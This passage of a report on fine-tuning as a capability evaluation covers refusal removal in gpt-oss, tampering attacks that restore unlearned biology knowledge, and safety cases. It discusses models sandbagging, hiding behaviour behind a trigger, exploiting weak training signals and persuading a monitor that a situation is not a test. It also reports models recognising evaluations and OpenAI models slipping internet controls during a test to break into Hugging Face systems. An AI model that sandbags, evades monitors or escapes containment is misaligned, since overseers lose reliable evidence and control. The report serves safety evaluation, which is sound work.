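OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR reports that the approval process led it to remove one reference to an earlier draft but did not change its conclusions.

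METR notes an important case outside the assumed threat. A biology company with more resources than the imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the new weights. Someone else could then misuse that model without paying for the training, so the budget behind a harmful capability can be much larger than the misuser's own.

### Later open-weight releases

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that developers should treat adversarial fine-tuning tests as necessary before releasing a model's weights. It also recommends that they consider a wider range of changes than OpenAI tested, including merging models and editing weights directly.

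Thinking Machines ran a more limited test before releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fine-tuned versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that the models added no new risk in these areas.

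Thinking Machines calls this a study of "worst-case capabilities", but describes no additional training in biology or cybersecurity. NVIDIA writes more accurately, on its page for Inkling, that such versions are meant to estimate "latent capability with safeguards removed". Once gpt-oss had stopped refusing, the browser and the biology training together raised its scores on OpenAI's four biology tests by another 2 to 9 points. A study that stops once the model complies would miss these gains.

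Removing refusals is likely to reveal even less in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that safeguards largely did not interfere with its tests of recent open-weight models. If a model already attempts the tasks, training it only to comply will barely change its score, and the developer will learn almost nothing about what specialised training could add.

Outsiders have already removed gpt-oss's refusals, the first step in what OpenAI simulated. CFG reports that hundreds of such versions have appeared since the model's release, which confirms that OpenAI was right not to count on refusals as a lasting safeguard. But removing refusals doesn't test whether a well-funded group could train gpt-oss to do better in biology or cybersecurity than OpenAI's own versions.

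The open-weight models available for comparison have also improved. In a 2026 exercise run by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, the open-weight model Kimi K3 attempted a simulated attack on a company's network. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2, which the institutes considered the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity as of June 2026, reached step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes judged Kimi K3 capable of attacking small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it initial access. A new model that matched Kimi K3 would add little to what people can already download, but it could still do much more harm than the models OpenAI used for comparison in 2025.

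## What a fine-tuned score can support in a safety argument

Before releasing a model, a developer usually wants to conclude from its tests that the model lacks a dangerous capability. For this purpose, a fine-tuned score that overstates the model's latent capability is safe but can cause a false alarm, while one that understates it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Models A and B from the earlier table both scored 61% after fine-tuning, but A's latent capability is 70% and B's is 47.5%. If the developer uses these scores to restrict every model with a latent capability of 65% or more, it will wrongly clear Model A. If it sets the limit at 55%, it will wrongly restrict Model B.

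Ruling a danger in means concluding that the model has the capability. A high fine-tuned score supports this conclusion for trainable capability, unless the score was luck, because the training run has just reached that level. For latent capability, the main risk of error is that fine-tuning taught the model an ability the original weights didn't hold. For example, a developer might filter dangerous biology out of its training data and then fine-tune the model on biology papers to test whether the filter worked. If the score rises because the papers taught the model biology, the developer could wrongly conclude that the filter failed and abandon it.

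The strength of the evidence from a fine-tuned score depends on how often fine-tuning fails to bring out a capability the model has, and how often it teaches one the model lacked. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous latent capability. Fine-tuning gives a high score to 18 of them and, through teaching, to 24 of the other 80. Only 2 of the 58 models with low scores have the latent capability, about 3%, compared with 18 of the 42 with high scores, or 43%. A low score is then good evidence that a model lacks the capability, but a high score is weak evidence that it has it. If fine-tuning instead brings out the capability in only 10 of the 20 models that have it, 10 of the 66 models with low scores have it, or 15%. Evaluators don't normally know how often their training fails in this way, so they can't calculate such a percentage from the score alone.

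### Standing in for misusers and for the model

Redwood Research breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of hidden weaknesses a model inserts into company code each month. The developer then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it. The last two steps are to elicit the model's best performance on the proxy and to extrapolate from that result to the original measure. Fine-tuning belongs to the elicitation step, so even with a perfect fine-tuned score, the developer has to justify the extrapolation.

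During elicitation, the developer replaces a person or model it can't trust with a substitute that should be at least as dangerous. In human-bounding elicitation, a test team stands in for the people who might misuse the model, and the safety argument depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the likely attackers and are probably more skilled. The open-source community as a whole is more capable than the contractors, but they can read the methods it publishes, just as the attackers can.

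This partly answers Chan's objection that testers never try as hard as everyone who uses a model after release. The team only has to match the people who would misuse the model, plus whatever help others give them. That help is the weak point of the argument, because a terrorist doesn't need to fine-tune a model if a skilled group has already published a fine-tuned version. The comparison also assumes that the model and the methods for using it stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the comparison when either changes.

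Generalization-bounding elicitation guards against the model itself doing something in deployment that it didn't do in testing, for instance because it was sandbagging. In place of the model, the developer tests a copy fine-tuned to do the dangerous task as well as possible. The copy's score is an upper bound only if three premises hold, and each can fail: a model that underperforms on the test also underperforms in training, the training signal penalises that underperformance, and the training removes it.

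If the evaluator randomly splits many questions from one source into training and test sets, a model that underperforms on one set is likely to underperform on the other, because it has no obvious reason to treat them differently. With only a handful of tasks, the one the model cares about may end up only in the test set by chance. Underperformance is also less likely to appear in both sets when the evaluator deliberately makes them differ to avoid teaching the model the skill being tested. Redwood Research gives the example of a model evading safety tests by waiting for a prompt that mentions the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn this from direct training, so success after such training would be little evidence that the original model could do it. Training on a less similar task avoids this problem but could let the model sandbag only on the test.

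Precautions against a score that is too high can therefore make it too low. Evaluators can largely avoid this problem when they test held-out facts, because they can keep the training and test facts separate while asking similar questions about both. The problem is harder to avoid with skills, because when two tasks are similar enough for training on one to expose sandbagging on the other, that training often teaches the model the second task too.

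Long answers create another gap between training and testing. In SFT, the model predicts each word of a demonstration from earlier words that someone else wrote, but in the test it continues from its own words. A model that can recognise its own writing could therefore imitate the demonstrations well in training and still do badly when it has to write the answer itself. Redwood Research suggests mixing human and model-written passages irregularly within each demonstration, so that the model can't predict whose words come next. Evaluators can also check whether the model has become much better at predicting good answers than at producing them. The problem hardly arises when the answer is a single letter, because the model has written nothing before it.

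Whether the training signal penalises underperformance depends on the task. On multiple-choice questions, an answer key penalises wrong answers. On longer tasks, RL with human graders fails if the graders can't tell a deliberately mediocre answer from the model's best, and SFT fails if the demonstrators can't do as well as the model. The model may also have an advantage that no tester thinks of. For example, it might recognise who runs an anonymous Twitter account from the writing style, and use this kind of knowledge to persuade an AI monitor that the situation isn't a test.

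Redwood Research expects training to remove most sandbagging that it penalises, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that a model should learn from few examples, just as it takes few examples to remove refusals. But rare sandbagging may survive. If a model withholds one answer in 200 and each withheld answer adds 4 bits to the loss on that question, the average loss rises by only 0.02 bits. Training may never remove sandbagging that adds so little to the loss, which matters if success on any one of the 200 tasks would be dangerous.

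In RL, exploration hacking could also keep the good behaviour from appearing. To counter this, people could suggest strategies for the model to try, or train a second model to suggest what they would after long thought. A third model would check whether the first model carried out the strategy competently, and if performance looked suspiciously poor, a person would write out the missing steps as training data. This approach only helps with strategies that people can think of.

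A developer could avoid much of this work by showing that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging. Signs of sandbagging include a score that breaks the trend from earlier models and failure on questions easier than those the model gets right. These irregularities are more noticeable when a model sandbags on only a few tasks. If it sandbags on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the behavior. In 2025, Redwood Research thought existing models weren't capable of such targeted sandbagging, and that prompting a helpful-only model would therefore be enough.

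That judgement is harder to defend now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that some leading models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour because of it. It cites tests of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation. The model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of how it would really behave. Those tests concerned behaviour rather than capability, but being able to recognise a test is one of the conditions for sandbagging on it.

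### Four kinds of access

The quantity a developer has to bound depends on who can change the weights. In the table, L is latent capability and C(B) is trainable capability within a budget B.

| Situation | What matters | What a high fine-tuned score supports | What a low fine-tuned score supports | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model that customers can only prompt | L, plus what users gain from documents and tools | Caution, though the training may have taught the ability | Ruling the danger out, if the training probably brought out what the model knew | Best prompting results with tools; a test for teaching if the score is high; recovery of planted abilities if it is low |
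| Closed model that customers can fine-tune | C(B), with B set by the service's limits and checks | Ruling the danger in, if customers could get similar data past the checks | Only that this run fell short | Training through the service itself; attempts to get harmful data past its checks |
| Stolen weights | C(B), with B set by the thieves' resources | Treating theft as dangerous, even if training taught the ability | Less concern about theft, if the test team outmatched the likely thieves | A comparison of data, money and skill; an assessment of the developer's security |
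| Published weights | C(B), with B set by the best-resourced group likely to train and share the model, now or later | Withholding the weights, unless existing open models are already as capable | Release, if there is enough room for later improvement | Tests with further pretraining and better tools; equally thorough tests of existing open models |

The developer gains much from separating teaching from elicitation only when customers can do no more than prompt the model. In that case, a held-out-facts test or a measurement of EDL might show that a high score came mostly from what the fine-tuning taught. The developer would still have to test the original model with relevant documents in the prompt, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given a relevant passage.

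If customers can fine-tune a model, limiting the amount of training may offer little protection. Che and colleagues raised scores by more than 25 points on six of their eight unlearned models with a single weight update, using 64 examples. The service would therefore have to recognise harmful data, which customers can disguise. An evaluator who trains the model without going through the service measures what would happen if the service's data checks failed completely.

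Thieves and people who download published weights can both wait for better training methods. A developer can respond to a worrying result by improving its security if nobody has stolen the weights yet, but it can't undo publication. Prompting tests alone are therefore least adequate before an open release, yet Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include attacks that change the weights.

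A developer may present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives examples of claims such a case might contain. One is that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Taken literally, this is a claim about C(B) with an unlimited budget, and no fine-tuned score can support it. Another is that the system could cause serious harm, but restrictions prevent this, nobody will modify the system to get around them, and nobody will steal the weights. To support that claim, the developer needs evidence about security and control more than about capability.

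The same paper groups refusal training with inability to cause harm, as limits that come from the model itself. The two are very different in an argument about modified weights, because a little fine-tuning can remove refusals, while a model that lacks the knowledge to cause harm has to learn it.

### Whether fine-tuning covers what prompts can do

When customers can only prompt a model, an evaluator would like to know whether fine-tuned scores usually exceed what the best prompts achieve. Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained with unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge of dual-use biology. They made 64 of these by applying eight unlearning methods and saving the model at eight points during training with each, and took the other one from other researchers. They tried five ways of finding prompts that recover the knowledge and six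 ways of tampering with the model, including LoRA and full fine-tuning.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack. Team members from UK AISI also used a prompt attack that they kept from the other researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods, using the saved version in which each method worked best:

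| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit-breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

For all eight methods, the best tampering attack scored between 7 and 40 points higher than the best prompt attack. So for suppressed knowledge, fine-tuning is a cautious, sometimes extremely cautious, substitute for prompts that evaluators haven't found. A company that judged the circuit-broken model by its score after tampering would assume it could reach 66%, although the best prompt attack reached only 28%. The higher figure would be a false alarm if users never found a much better prompt.

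TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) was the only method that resisted most of the fine-tuning attacks, but it damaged the model so badly that its output was often not fluent. A low score after fine-tuning therefore meant little, because the model had also lost much of its general ability.

The original model, which isn't one of the 65, is an important exception. It is closer to what evaluators normally test because nobody had deliberately suppressed its knowledge of biology. Prompts raised its score to 75%, while no form of tampering took it above 71%. Fine-tuning had little suppressed knowledge to restore, so it had no large gain to make up for whatever it failed to bring out. The researchers had optimised most of the prompt attacks on 64 questions from the same test, so some of the extra points may come from better use of the answer options rather than more knowledge of biology. Even so, an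 evaluator would have been wrong to treat the fine-tuned score as the most a user could get from this model.

The result on 64 of 65 models is also less reassuring than it sounds. All the models come from one original model, and eight versions from the same training run are likely to behave alike. Che and colleagues looked only for attacks that work on every question, to avoid counting prompts that simply force a particular answer. A real user can write a different prompt for each question, and some users will do better than the study's five methods.

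Tampering also improved predictions of how well the best prompt attack would do. Che and colleagues made these predictions from the results of four attacks, and the correlation was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when they could include tampering. They repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama, eight of which other developers or researchers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompting, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between the two.

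### Turning a score into an estimate

A fine-tuned score is more useful when the evaluators state their budget, because readers can then compare it with what likely misusers could spend. Bengio and colleagues recommend that reports also record the system's version and environment, how the evaluators elicited its performance, and the assumptions that connect the result to a risk. None of this shows that the evaluators spent the budget well, since a team could spend a million dollars training on poor demonstrations.

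Several runs are better than one only if they don't fail for the same reason. In the example of 100 models, one run missed 10 of the 20 dangerous models, which made up 15% of the 66 low scorers. If an evaluator made three such runs and the misses were independent, all three would miss only two or three of the dangerous models. Assuming the same harmless models scored low each time, about 4% of the models that scored low in every run would be dangerous. But if the evaluator took the demonstrations for all three runs from the same weak model, the runs might all miss the same 10 dangerous models, which would leave the figure at 15%.

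Changing the random seed therefore protects only against bad luck. To guard against a mistake that all the runs share, the evaluator has to vary the training method, the source of the demonstrations and the format of the task. In the GPT-3.5 chess experiment, for example, every copy trained on the move-by-move format had the same weakness. However, no selection of formats covers everything an outsider might try.

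Evaluators can also check whether the score levels off as they put in more effort. Suppose a model scores 52% after training on 100 examples, 59% after 200, 61% after 400 and 61% after 800. More examples of the same kind would probably add little. But a plateau can depend on the training method as well as the model. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on a weaker model's answers, the scores stayed below the models' ceilings no matter how many answers they used. Scores can also stay flat for a long time during RL because the model hasn't yet had its first success. If the score keeps rising, the extra data may be bringing out capability the model already had or adding new capability. To tell which, the evaluator needs some measure of how much capability the training adds.

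Planted abilities offer the most direct evidence of how much a training procedure misses. Redwood Research thinks a few varied tests of this kind could be fairly strong evidence, because there are theoretical reasons to expect training to remove sandbagging whatever its cause. But Le and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked well on ordinary locks and recovered at most 19% of what circuit-breaking had hidden in one small model. A sufficiently capable model might also sandbag on the tests evaluators use to check their methods.

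Evaluators can use these measurements to set the size of a safety margin. For example, if a fine-tuned model scores 61% on a four-choice test with 868 questions, and we assume that the training taught it nothing, the score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A cautious evaluator might therefore use 64.3%, which is two standard errors higher. Correcting for guessing reduces this to 52.4%. If the evaluator's procedure recovered at least 80% of planted knowledge, the original model may have contained up to 52.4/0.8 = 65.5% of the facts. Guessing would get a quarter of the remaining questions right, which gives an upper estimate of 74% for latent capability, 13 points above the measured score.

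If the recovery rate were 90%, the estimate would be 69%. With the 19% rate that Le and colleagues found for circuit-breaking, the calculation can't rule out a perfect score. The margin is therefore reliable only if the model's real knowledge is about as easy to bring out as the planted knowledge was. It also covers only latent capability. A margin for C(B) would have to allow for better training methods and data, and planted abilities can't be used to estimate the effect of those improvements.

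Repeating the evaluation reduces that uncertainty, as long as the developer still controls the weights. But the result doesn't show what the model could do with methods that don't exist yet, and the model remains available between tests.

### What rules and company policies require

Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should match the elicitation that likely misusers could manage. This sets a budget B for the evaluator, but a developer that wants an upper bound has to exceed what those misusers could manage.

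OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly describes how the company complies with the code and with California's law on advanced AI. OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because elicitation methods and the software around models keep improving. This is more cautious than OpenAI's 2025 description of adversarial fine-tuning as a test of gpt-oss's "upper-bound capabilities".

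Before deployment, OpenAI runs evaluations that serve as proxies for the real danger, and compares the scores with thresholds it set in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a new level of risk, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI then looks for further evidence, such as tests by human experts or outside organisations.

An elicited score is a lower bound on what a model can do, so it can't rule out a dangerous capability by itself. A low score can still support a safety argument if the test is much easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't find a mistake in a written laboratory protocol, even after serious attempts at elicitation, is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through all the stages of making a pathogen. The difference in difficulty acts as a safety margin, but the developer still has to show that it is large enough.

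OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It accepts more false alarms to miss fewer dangers. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. If the reasoning relies on a low fine-tuned score, the publication of a better training method would be one such condition.

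OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose 2025 version the company used for gpt-oss, sets out the consequences of a high result. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, the next level up, it also requires safeguards during development. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun rewriting this framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

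METR surveyed developers' policies, including those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and listed full elicitation as a common element. Anthropic tests models without refusal training in case someone steals the weights. But full elicitation doesn't always give a clear answer. Bengio and colleagues note that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all warned in 2025 that their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in some of their models.

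A company in that position has to argue from its safeguards instead of from the model's inability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case of this kind, adapted from one by Google DeepMind. The original relied on showing that a model wasn't good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation to cause serious harm. One objection the paper considers is that tools, memory, supporting software and accumulated context might make a model stealthier than it was when evaluated. This objection is unresolved, and it would also apply to a fine-tuned score unless the evaluator had tested the model with the same additions. Many such objections would defeat an argument from inability alone. They weaken the new safety case less because it depends mainly on controls, and according to the paper there is a strong case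 for dropping the argument from inability entirely.

OpenAI similarly argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a leading model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI's complexity makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company combines alignment, isolated environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring from training to release.

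A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that a model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by OpenAI staff, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standards, the company may stop training or withhold the model. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. After release, it relies more on alignment, automated filters and investigations of misuse. A low fine-tuned score would be only one piece of evidence in such a review.

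The same report shows that testing can be dangerous. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators who try to bring out as much of a dangerous capability as possible also have to contain the resulting model.

Bengio and colleagues describe testing more pessimistically than these policies do. They write that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. In their view, current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, and established methods can't give high-confidence assurances about worst-case risks. They describe helpful-only models, tools and small changes to the weights as ways to reduce the underestimate, but don't suggest that any of these removes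 it.

If a model's weights are published or stolen, its fine-tuned score should be read as a lower bound, because someone else may train the model better. If customers can only prompt the model, the score is not always a lower bound, since fine-tuning can teach the model to do things the original weights could not. For short factual questions, an evaluator who has plenty of good training data and has successfully recovered planted knowledge can reasonably think that the model's latent capability is below the fine-tuned score plus a margin. This does not provide high-confidence assurance, but it may be enough for a company that keeps control of the weights and can correct a mistake.

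Developers who publish their weights need stronger evidence, which may soon be harder to get. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and report that several developers of closed models can no longer rule out a high level of biological risk. They therefore want developers to test for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before releasing weights.
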